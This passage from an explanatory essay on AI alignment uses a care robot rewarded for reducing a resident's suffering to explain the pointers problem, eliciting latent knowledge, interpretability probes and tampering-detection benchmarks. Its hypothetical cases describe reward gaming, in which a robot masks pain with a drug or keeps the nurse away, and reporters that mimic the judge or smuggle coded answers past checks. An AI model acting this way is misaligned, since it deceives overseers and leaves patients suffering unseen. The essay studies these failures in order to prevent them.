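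*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that vary in difficulty, some of which involve changes in the level of detail. By that standard, recombining pain and fear is probably easier than finding suffering in a simulation of nerves.

Early language models showed a partial match between human and learned categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a classifier that had to sort examples into its own subclasses before answering a yes-or-no question. With input from the language models BERT and ELMo, it formed stable subclasses, some of which matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, had no counterpart in the human labels.

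### Whose concept of suffering?

Suppose the resident's daughter wants her mother not to suffer, even on nights she will never hear about. Her wish is about her mother's real state, but she can only express it in terms of her own model of the world, where "suffering" is a latent variable, something she infers rather than observes. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models, and that those variables may correspond to nothing in a machine's model or in the world. For example, if someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy, an AI can't fulfill that wish because ghosts don't exist.

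Wentworth treats a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise

E[u(Z)],

the expected utility of the latent variables Z in the person's model. An AI that watches these choices can learn only how the person acts on estimates of Z. The choices don't show how the person values things they have estimated wrongly, or things they can never affect.

In his example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people mainly want to avoid news about killings. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that such an AI would also treat suffering as acceptable whenever people couldn't see it.

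The robot also has to choose between the daughter's model of the world and its own. Suppose the daughter believes that on bad days her mother is "not really there" and feels nothing. If the robot adopts the daughter's model, it will wrongly predict that rough handling does no harm on those days. If it keeps its own, it may have no variable for being "there", and so no way to represent part of what the daughter wants.

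Unlike "ghost", the word "suffering" clearly refers to something, since people know suffering from their own lives. It is less clear that the word refers to a single quantity, which a reward function needs.

### Variables that fit the same labels

Suppose the designers search the robot's model for a variable that matches the nurses' labels. The table shows two labelled cases from ordinary care and three that the robot could cause or leave unchanged.

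| Case | Suffering | Visible distress | What the nurse will write | Inflammation in the hip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: her hip flares up and she groans | High | High | High | High |
| Labelled: medicine has calmed the hip and she rests | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| New: a drug relaxes her face but leaves the pain | High | Low | Low | High |
| New: the robot keeps the nurse away while she groans | High | High | Low | High |
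| New: medicine calms the hip, but she lies silent and terrified | High | Low | Low | Low |

All four variables fit the labels. A robot rewarded for reducing visible distress can use the drug. One rewarded for what the nurse will write can use the drug or keep the nurse away. A robot rewarded for reducing inflammation has no reason to comfort the resident at night.

More labels from ordinary care may not help much. If visible distress differs from suffering on one ordinary evening in 500, there is a 13.5% chance that 1,000 labelled evenings include no such case. But once the robot's reward depends on visible distress, the robot can make such evenings routine. Optimisation often exploits such gaps. Soares cites an automated search that was meant to find an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

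For the third variable, what the nurse will write, more labels can make matters worse. The nurse supplied the labels, so they match her judgement even when it is wrong about the resident's suffering. Training on them can favour a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude, over a direct translator, which outputs what the model represents as true.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, and the exam can be written to reveal those mistakes. The same exam is a valid test of a language model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. Fifty correct judgements about pain might be good evidence that a trainee nurse understands it, but weaker evidence that a variable inside a network represents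 it.

### The hope that learners converge

One reply is that the problem may be easier than it looks because different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, which Wentworth and others call natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that researchers can sometimes merge separately trained networks. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model.

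Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything that connects the two observations. An agent's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

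The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any large region of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region don't help predict those of another.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, the other agent's latent variable determines it. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so they share it, and whatever they share must pass through the other agent's latent variable. They also prove that no weaker condition guarantees this, because the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so Λ has to be a function of each. The results hold approximately if a little uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing either observation.

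Suffering fails this test in the earlier example of the grimace and the complaint. The two signs are independent given whether the resident is suffering, so mediation holds. Redundancy fails because it requires each sign alone to leave almost no uncertainty about whether she is suffering. An even chance of suffering is 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, 0.60 bits remain after learning whether she grimaces, and 0.70 bits after learning whether she complains.

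Larger bundles of evidence leave much less uncertainty about her state. Suppose her state lasts for two days, and on each day the robot checks ten signs, each of which appears with probability 0.7 if she is suffering and 0.1 if she is not. If the signs are independent given her state, one day's record leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Suffering would then be close to a natural latent, and a different learner that makes the same predictions should have some counterpart for it.

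But suppose a sedative suppresses every sign on both days in one case in five, whether or not she is suffering. The uncertainty left by one day's record rises to about 0.34 bits. Mediation fails too, since a blank first day suggests sedation and therefore a blank second day. In this case, the two records reliably share how much distress she shows. Learners might well converge on displayed distress, and their agreement would make it look like the right concept.

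Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes them for usually using examples like gases, dogs and trees, and rarely anything as abstract as friendship. It proposes a wider set of test cases, including consciousness. One reader notes in the comments that concepts such as "pest" and "flourishing" include a judgement of good or bad. Suffering does too, if it is an undesired state. A learner with no stake in a resident's welfare may still need the concept, because what people find unbearable affects what they do. This argument is weakest for residents who can do very little.

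### Extrapolating from easy cases

Designers might hope for an automatic method that starts from cases everyone can judge and extends the concept to harder ones. Alignment researchers have debated an argument for doubting that such a method could exist. Suppose that, given a set of correctly labelled easy cases, the method was guaranteed never to classify the resident as comfortable when she wasn't, and to correctly identify at least one comfortable case outside the set. Designers could add that case to the set and run the method again. If the process never stalled, it would eventually settle every case, including those that depend on what people value. But the original labels covered only easy factual questions, so it is unclear where the information about values would come from.

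In one example from the debate, a surgeon turns a pet dog's entire body into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A method that extended "healthy dog" and "safe diamond" from easy cases would have to treat the same transformation differently for dogs and diamonds, which would require knowing what people want from each.

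This does not prove that the method is impossible. The process could, for instance, stop before the contentious cases and report them as unclear. A planner could then restrict itself to clearly good outcomes. For the care robot, that might mean a resident who is awake, has had treatment, sleeps well and says she is comfortable. The robot would avoid relying on sedation even when sedation is the kindest choice. The argument also assumes that the easy labels are correct, which is harder to ensure for suffering than for diamonds, because nurses can misjudge even a resident who seems clearly comfortable.

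### Labels that come out true by accident

Another objection comes from logic. Training a component to interpret a model means looking for a way to match words to parts of the model so that the labels are true. A large model has many such ways, and some could match "suffering" to something unrelated.

Suppose the model has 10,000 on/off variables that behave like independent coin flips, and the designers have 20 labelled cases. Any pair of variables defines a new one, which is on when exactly one of the two is on. There are about 50 million pairs, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels. So roughly 48 pairs would match every label purely by coincidence.

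Doubling the number of labels to 40 would almost certainly eliminate these accidental matches, and a preference for simple interpretations would also help. But neither would rule out visible distress, which is simple and doesn't match the labels by accident. A harder problem is that a flexible enough interpreter could predict what the nurses would say and then choose a reading of the model that makes their answers true. It would apply that reading consistently, but the reading would be wrong.

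One suggested remedy is to study how the model computes a variable and what it uses the variable for, and to track the variable from when it first appears in training. If a candidate variable for suffering changed whenever someone covered the camera, even though the model had registered the cover, that would be evidence against the candidate. This approach uses evidence that labels alone leave out. It still depends on experts who can read networks correctly, and an interpreter trained on their readings would learn their systematic mistakes.

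### How brains might do it

Human brains seem to have solved a version of this problem. Genes can't contain a labelled list of everyone who might suffer, yet most people come to care about the suffering of others. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has proposed an explanation.

In Byrnes's account, innate circuits deep in the brain produce reward and punishment, while the cortex learns a model of the world from scratch. The innate circuits have no direct access to the learned concepts. They could detect a large spider in view, for example, but not the knowledge that one is hiding behind the door. Predictors connect the two systems by learning which activity in the cortex tends to precede an innate reaction. The thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one, so it activates the predictor, and this alone can produce punishment. Byrnes suggests that thoughts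 of a friend in pain work similarly, even when the friend is far away. The reward then depends on a learned concept that nobody had to locate or label.

Another version of the idea needs no special circuit, because an efficient model would represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways. A predictor trained on a person's own pain would then partly respond to other people's. Byrnes objects that experience should correct this error. Someone who watches a friend eat chocolate may at first expect to taste it, but the expectation should fade when the taste never comes. Something must therefore preserve the response to other people's pain, and Byrnes attributes this to a circuit centred on the hypothalamus, though the circuit's details are still hypothetical.

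Byrnes's proposal doesn't yet explain exactly how that circuit distinguishes a glimpse of someone else's pain from a person's own passing feelings, or how it classes someone as a friend or an enemy, which in his account determines whether their pain feels bad or good. Copying the mechanism also wouldn't ensure that a machine responded to suffering itself because, as Byrnes notes, sympathy depends on how another person seems to be doing, and some people even feel sorry for teddy bears. Sympathy leads people to relieve suffering, but also to look away, persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or stop seeing the sufferer as a person. A care robot with this kind of reward could learn to leave the room when the resident was in pain. The robot might also have no pain of its own from which to learn the concept, so its designers would need another starting point.

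## Training a model to report what it knows and not what people would conclude

Designers who can't find the variable for suffering by inspecting a robot's model might train another network to read the model's internal state and answer plain-language questions such as "Is this resident suffering?" It is hard to get answers that reflect what the model represents rather than what a person would conclude from the footage. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety.

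### A diamond, a camera and a question

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions that score best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. The predicted footage could be the same for a plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that lets a thief take it and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

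To predict what the camera will show after such a theft, the predictor probably has to represent the picture in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which answers questions from the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases where people can confidently answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

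For the care robot, the predictor would forecast the video, sound and care notes that follow each action, and the question would be whether the resident is suffering. The easy cases might include residents who can still say how they feel. In the hard cases, the robot has done something no nurse would recognise.

Anyone could settle the vault question by opening the door, but this question has no such check. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers. They argue that these may be enough to keep people safe, since if it is unclear whether people are "alive, healthy, happy", something has already gone wrong. But nursing homes have unclear cases from the start, and dementia had made this resident hard to read before the robot arrived.

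### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator. The translator answers by converting the predictor's variables into the concepts people use. The simulator needs only the predicted footage and the actions, and reasons from them as a person would.

Suppose nurses label n evenings. For evening i, let sᵢ be what the predictor represents about the resident's suffering, oᵢ what the nurse can see and hear, and h(oᵢ) her conclusion. The label is h(oᵢ), so

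errors of the human simulator = 0

errors of the direct translator = number of evenings on which sᵢ ≠ h(oᵢ).

If the predictor and the nurses are right every evening, neither reporter makes an error, and the training loss does not distinguish them. If the predictor is right but the nurses miss 30 silent sufferers in 10,000 evenings, the direct translator is marked wrong 30 times and the human simulator never is, so training favours the human simulator.

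Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they think designers can reduce them. Training could penalise only answers that a person is sure are worse than some alternative. Another AI could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour in doubtful cases. They think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care, but nurses' judgements of pain in people with dementia are wrong far more often than that.

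### Using the reporter as a reward

The choice between the two reporters matters most when the answer becomes the robot's reward. The reward is one minus the probability of suffering that the reporter gives. In the earlier case, the resident has an even chance of suffering, and pain relief lowers that chance to 0.2. Suppose the robot can also give her a drug that stops her from grimacing or complaining but leaves the pain. The nurses correctly account for pain relief but don't know about this drug, so they interpret her silence as they would on any other evening and put the chance of suffering at 0.07.

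| Robot's action | True chance of suffering | Average reward from a direct translator | Average reward from a human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a nurse with pain relief | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives the drug that hides the signs | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Until the robot tries the drug, the designers couldn't tell from its rewards which reporter they had. After that, a human simulator trains the robot towards evenings that would look free of suffering to a nurse, even if the predictor represents the resident's pain correctly throughout. An accurate predictor makes the problem worse, because a robot that can predict exactly what the nurses will see can choose the plans that hide pain best.

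A wider search is also more likely to find such plans. If one plan in 10,000 hides every sign without a nurse noticing, a search through 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of including one, while a search through 50,000 has a 99% chance.

### Making the human simulator cost more

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, designers can try to make training select the right one by some other criterion. Christiano and colleagues test such ideas in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method produces a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method.

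The builder might start by penalising complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how nurses reason, while a direct translator needs only a translation for each concept. This can fail with a large predictor, because the translation can grow with the predictor while the nurses' reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are on in each large square, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or travel. A direct translator must store the full pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a human simulator needs to store only how the objects behave. If the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is simpler. Similarly, if a predictor simulated the resident's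 nerves, a translator would have to specify which patterns of firing amount to suffering, whereas a nurse's rules about grimaces might fit on a few pages.

Limiting computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to repeat a nurse's reasoning for every question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The translator loses this advantage if the nurse's reasoning is easy to carry out in the training cases and the predictor is so large that looking things up in it is slow. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training cases would be hard enough to favour the translator.

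The builder can also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predicted footage comes last, and a human simulator seems to need it. But the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose the robot gives the drug at seven o'clock, and the predictor computes that the resident's face will be calm before it computes whether the pain will pass by itself. A reporter that answers "not suffering" at this point uses fewer results than one that waits for the result about the pain.

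Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it should work with any predictor that outputs them, while a direct translator fits only one. The breaker replies with a human simulator that first checks which predictor it is attached to and gives nonsense answers if the predictor is the wrong one. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might.

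Consistency checks compare answers across cases. Imagine two almost identical evenings on which the robot gives the drug, except that on one of them the camera records it and the nurses know what the drug does. A human simulator reports possible pain on the recorded evening and comfort on the other, and someone comparing the answers would notice the inconsistency. If training compares evenings at random, a false story has to stay consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might take the least computation. The counterexample is a reporter that produces whatever answers look consistent. For example, it could describe the pain as passing soon after every dose. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that a reporter could find one without much computation,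 and call this part of their argument far from conclusive.

### What the prize competition added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win if it survived every counterexample published so far, so a prize did not mean that the method worked. The center had already considered many of the ideas, and it found a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

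One family of proposals rewards a reporter when its answers depend on the predictor's state. Suppose the predictor forecasts two evenings with identical footage, but the resident is comfortable on one and in pain on the other. A direct translator gives different answers for the two evenings, while a human simulator must give the same answer. So it seems reasonable to reward answers that vary even when the footage does not.

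A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary digits. If a nurse who saw the footage would put the chance of suffering at 30%, the reporter uses the digits to answer "yes" for 30% of states and "no" for the rest. Its answers depend on the predictor's state, but not on the part that represents pain. If half the residents in these cases are suffering, the reporter is right only half the time. The center gave the best proposals of this kind only an honourable mention, because a human simulator needs almost nothing extra to randomize its answers.

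Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied, so they proposed rewarding the reporter when another AI could use its answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help much, but a code would. The reporter could write "she is comfortable" when some variable is high and "she seems comfortable" when it is low. Allowing only "yes" and "no" would prevent this, but the reporter could then carry its code in the answers to questions that people can't check, such as questions about the resident's dreams or whether she is in pain behind a calm face.

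The table gives some of the other prize-winning ideas.

| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | If a thief raises a screen slightly faster each time, a human simulator's answer flips once the screen goes up between two camera frames | The predictor may store its beliefs as sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
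| Train a series of reporters as the predictor grows | Updating an honest reporter may be easier than replacing it with a human simulator | The predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is the easier addition |
| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons like a person | The help seems useful only if the predictor describes the world truthfully | The predictor can describe an imaginary room with a computer in it, so that the helper spends its time on whatever calculation the predictor needs |

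### Better judges

Designers could improve the labels instead of changing the penalties. In the vault, a person could plan the tampering herself and then label the result. Other people watching the footage would miss what she did, so a reporter that simulated them would get her cases wrong. A nurse could similarly give the masking drug under supervision and label the calm face that follows as possible pain. This would help with that drug, but the nurse would know only that she had hidden the signs, whereas the person in the vault knows where the diamond is because she moved it.

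The remaining weakness is that the reporter may learn to simulate a better judge. It could reason as well as the cleverest person, check for every trick a human could think of, and still miss tricks that depend on facts no human knows. Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants help people learn those facts. Even so, training a network might find useful regularities faster than any process could explain them to people, so the predictor would still know things its judges did not.

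Some entrants in the prize competition suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter might extrapolate only to a judge somewhat better than the last one. Tagging each label with a number for the judge who gave it would prevent the reporter from imitating a single judge throughout. But the simplest way to fit such data is to learn how each numbered judge behaves, and nothing then determines how the reporter would answer for a judge who never existed.

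In August 2026, Harris, Corra and colleagues published a method called *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which works much like these numbered labels. During training, each prompt describes how the evaluator will judge the answer, including the evaluator's faults. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. For the resident, the training labels might be "judged from a three-second video" or "judged after a night's observation", and the final label would be "judged by someone who knew exactly how she felt".

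They tested the method in two small experiments, neither of which involved hidden facts about a person. In one, they trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on political writing with four known slants and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked for unbiased writing, a label that had not appeared in training. Another language model judged the results even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training without them.

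The other experiment is closer to the problem of a fallible judge. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for approving one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated s as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. When Harris and colleagues set the level to 0%, the rate of false approvals was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and in three of them the model did not lose its original habit of agreeing.

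The reward explains part of this result. On the half or so of training prompts where s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than approving it. Without the label, the two choices earned the same reward on average, so the reward did not push the model to change. With the label, the model could distinguish the honest half of its training from the rest, and at 0% it continued the behavior that had already been rewarded in the honest half. A reporter for suffering would need to go further, because on evenings when the robot hides every sign, no nurse in the training data would have given the right answer.

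Harris and colleagues recognise the risk that a model will discount a description of an ideal evaluator as implausible and respond as it would to the evaluators it has encountered. They expect the description to have some influence, because a model in training benefits from using any information about its evaluator, but they remain uncertain. They also argue that describing the faults in one's feedback is easier than removing them, which is often true. For example, a care home can record how long a nurse watched, even if it can't tell whether she was right.

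### A proof about feedback

The counterexamples so far are informal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the AI system considers most probable. If the system is capable enough and has enough information, its answers are honest exactly when they are truthful. Correct feedback can therefore reward honesty during training.

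What happens afterwards depends on the evaluator. They prove two results about systems that choose the best-rewarded answer under every change in their surroundings:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every such system gives the evaluator's answer, even when it is wrong.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that looks only at behaviour may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers.

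The first result occurs because the answer "comfortable" earns the most reward for a sedated resident if nurses regularly mistake sedation for comfort. In the second case, honest answers and the evaluator's answers earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward can't separate them.

The proof shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee that a model reports what it knows. It does not show that a human simulator is likely or rule out methods that look inside the network, which Christiano and colleagues had also thought necessary. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI system represent the world using the same variables, so they do not cover the case in which the model has no counterpart to the nurses' idea of suffering.

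### Whether a method must work in the worst case

A method that fails in an imagined case might still work in practice. Perhaps a network trained on easy questions about pain would become a direct translator without special effort, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. Christiano and colleagues mention researchers who expect something like this. They also concede that one of their favourite illustrations, a predictor that models the world in terms of fundamental physics, is not very likely. They worry more about a predictor whose learned calculations are tangled together and don't neatly match any human concept.

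They give two main reasons for demanding a method that works whatever the predictor has learned. Methods that suit present systems may fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to replace them. Testing an idea on paper is also quicker than building it. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay about his return to lead the center, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He adds that people may apply these methods badly even if they hold up.

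For a reward based on suffering, "worst case" can mean two things. The first is the worst predictor that training could produce. A care home has only one predictor, so if its reporter turned out to be a direct translator, it would not matter that the same method could have failed with another predictor. The second is the worst situation that the robot could bring about with the predictor it has. A demanding standard is hard to avoid for this second meaning, because the robot's training favours whichever situations the reporter scores as better than they are.

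### The center's later research

The Alignment Research Center has since dropped most of the methods in the 2021 report, which its overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". From late 2022 it favoured mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to work without a reporter. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example to address how to distinguish a diamond that stays there from one that only appears to.

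The idea is to explain why a model gives a certain output in trusted cases, and raise an alarm when the same output comes about in another way. In trusted footage, the resident's face is calm because she is comfortable. If the predictor later forecasts a calm face because a drug has relaxed it, the usual explanation no longer applies. This method wouldn't require finding a variable for suffering. But a new painkiller that worked would also produce calm in an unfamiliar way, so the method would need to distinguish it from a drug that only hides pain.

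In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and assuming it will behave similarly on the rest. If no tested evening includes the masking drug, sampling can't show how a reporter would answer on one that does. The center wants to estimate behaviour from the network's internal workings instead. It already has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling for one simple type of network, on average over random settings of its weights. Training shapes the weights of real networks, so the center plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

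Anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" at the Alignment Research Center, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers. He writes that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that the center has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thinks neural networks probably have explanations of the kind the center is looking for, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%.

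Even if the center's tools for estimating how often a model will do something bad succeeded completely, designers would still have to define "bad" in a form that a computer can apply. The Alignment Research Center researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. He describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem that the center's tools would have to handle.

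## Probes for the real state, and probes used as rewards

A probe is a small classifier that turns a network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, into a single estimate, such as the chance that the resident is suffering. It has much less capacity to learn how a nurse reasons than a reporter that answers questions in plain language. Designers can train a probe in minutes and attach it to an existing network without changing the network.

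### How to train a probe

Suppose nurses have labelled a set of evenings as "suffering" or "comfortable". The designers run the robot's model on the records of each evening and save the activations h at one layer, which may be a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

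Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities for the evenings labelled "suffering" and low ones for the rest. The designers then test it on labelled evenings left out of training.

A quicker method averages the activations over the suffering evenings, subtracts the average over the comfortable ones, and uses the difference as w. Researchers call w a direction because activations that lie further along it get higher scores.

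Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe can do well on it and still greatly underestimate every resident's chance of suffering.

What a direction represents depends on the examples used to find it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that marks correct answers to multiple-choice questions. When they compared correct answers with no answer, they got a very consistent direction that was nearly useless for this purpose. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right answer 27.6% of the time, while choosing the answer the model found most probable was right 44.4% of the time. The direction mostly marked the presence of an answer. When they compared correct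 answers with wrong ones, the resulting direction picked the right answer 66.5% of the time. Similarly, designers who compared a suffering resident with an empty room would get a direction that is good at detecting people, whether or not they are suffering.

### What a high score can mean

Suppose the probe classifies 95% of new evenings correctly. Several things could explain this:

- The network represents the resident's suffering and uses this to predict what she will do next.
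- The activations contain information about her suffering, but the network makes no use of it.
- The activations contain a surface cue that usually goes with suffering, such as a line in the care notes saying that someone called the nurse.

More examples of the same kind cannot show which probe tracks suffering, because a probe that tracks visible distress, or the answer a human simulator would give, can fit the same labels.

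Testing a probe where a surface cue misleads can reveal whether the probe relies on that cue. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise three properties of a request to a language model: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. After training on 1,600 requests, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests across four language models.

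The researchers then tried 220 requests with deceptive wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that someone must check the current inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes got all three properties right only 58% to 62% of the time. Classifiers given the text but not the models' activations fell from 83–86% on ordinary requests to 36–39%. Wording alone could therefore produce most of the high score on ordinary requests, although the probes had also picked up something beyond wording.

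The loss of accuracy was uneven. For Llama 3.1, accuracy on whether a request would change something in the world fell only from 99% to 97%, even when the wording was meant to mislead on that point. Accuracy on whether the request needed processing fell from 97% to 67%. Misleading signs, such as a relaxed face on a resident with a painful hip, could likewise fool a probe for suffering in some cases and not in others.

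The prompts used to build a probe can matter more than the model it is supposed to measure. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes meant to show whether a language model registers that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside every pair.

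Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, scores tended to rise with model size for 21 of the pairs and fall for 15, so a researcher who picked one pair could have reported either trend. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For different pairs, the similarity was 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

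Noël also scored directions that carried no information about testing, and they still reproduced a substantial part of the published results. The standard test set makes this easy, because its "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "ordinary" ones are real users' requests. A wider range of prompts would help, but more examples alone would not repair the measurement. For suffering, this means building the probe from many descriptions of pain and comfort and checking that they give roughly the same direction.

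Choo and colleagues did not test whether the network uses what a probe detects. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along a direction and observing the effect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model processed the description of an activity made it choose that activity more often, and strengthening "hostile" made it choose the activity less often. Across 35 directions, the probe scores closely predicted the size of the change (r = 0.85).

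Designers could test the care robot's model by strengthening a candidate direction for suffering. If the direction represents suffering, the model should then predict that the resident will sleep badly and flinch when someone moves her leg. If the model predicts only a grimace, the direction represents visible distress.

### When activations contain more than the model's answers

Probes were more accurate than asking the model directly when Choo and colleagues compared the two. They gave the four models definitions of the three properties and four worked examples, then asked them to classify the requests. The models classified 54% to 69% correctly, which was 25 to 38 percentage points below the probes. For Llama 3.1, only the probes were right on 29.6% of requests, and only the model's answer was right on 3.6%.

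The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests and the models were given four. Some labels also follow conventions, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only looking something up, even if the user clearly means to book. A probe can learn these conventions in training, so part of the gap may come from that training and not from knowledge that the model failed to express.

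Armstrong and colleagues' result is harder to explain in this way, because their directions needed only fifty labelled questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using the directions to choose among answers gave the right one 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the model's most probable answer. Judging whether a single answer is correct is harder than choosing the best of several, and on that task the direction's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities.

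Their directions also did not carry over between kinds of question. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for factual reasoning, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another. If suffering resembles correctness in this way, a probe trained on pain from a bad hip may detect nothing when the resident is frightened or grieving, and designers would need labels for each kind of suffering.

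### Redwood's tampering benchmarks

Some years earlier, researchers had tried to use a model's internal knowledge to detect faked evidence. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built four sets of test cases. Each case has a true outcome, which the detection method never sees in training, and several yes-or-no measurements of that outcome.

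In the trusted data, which represents simple situations that people fully understand, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted data, they may not. When every measurement is positive, a case is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. A detection method has to score real positives above fake ones, and its AUROC measures how often it does.

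| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
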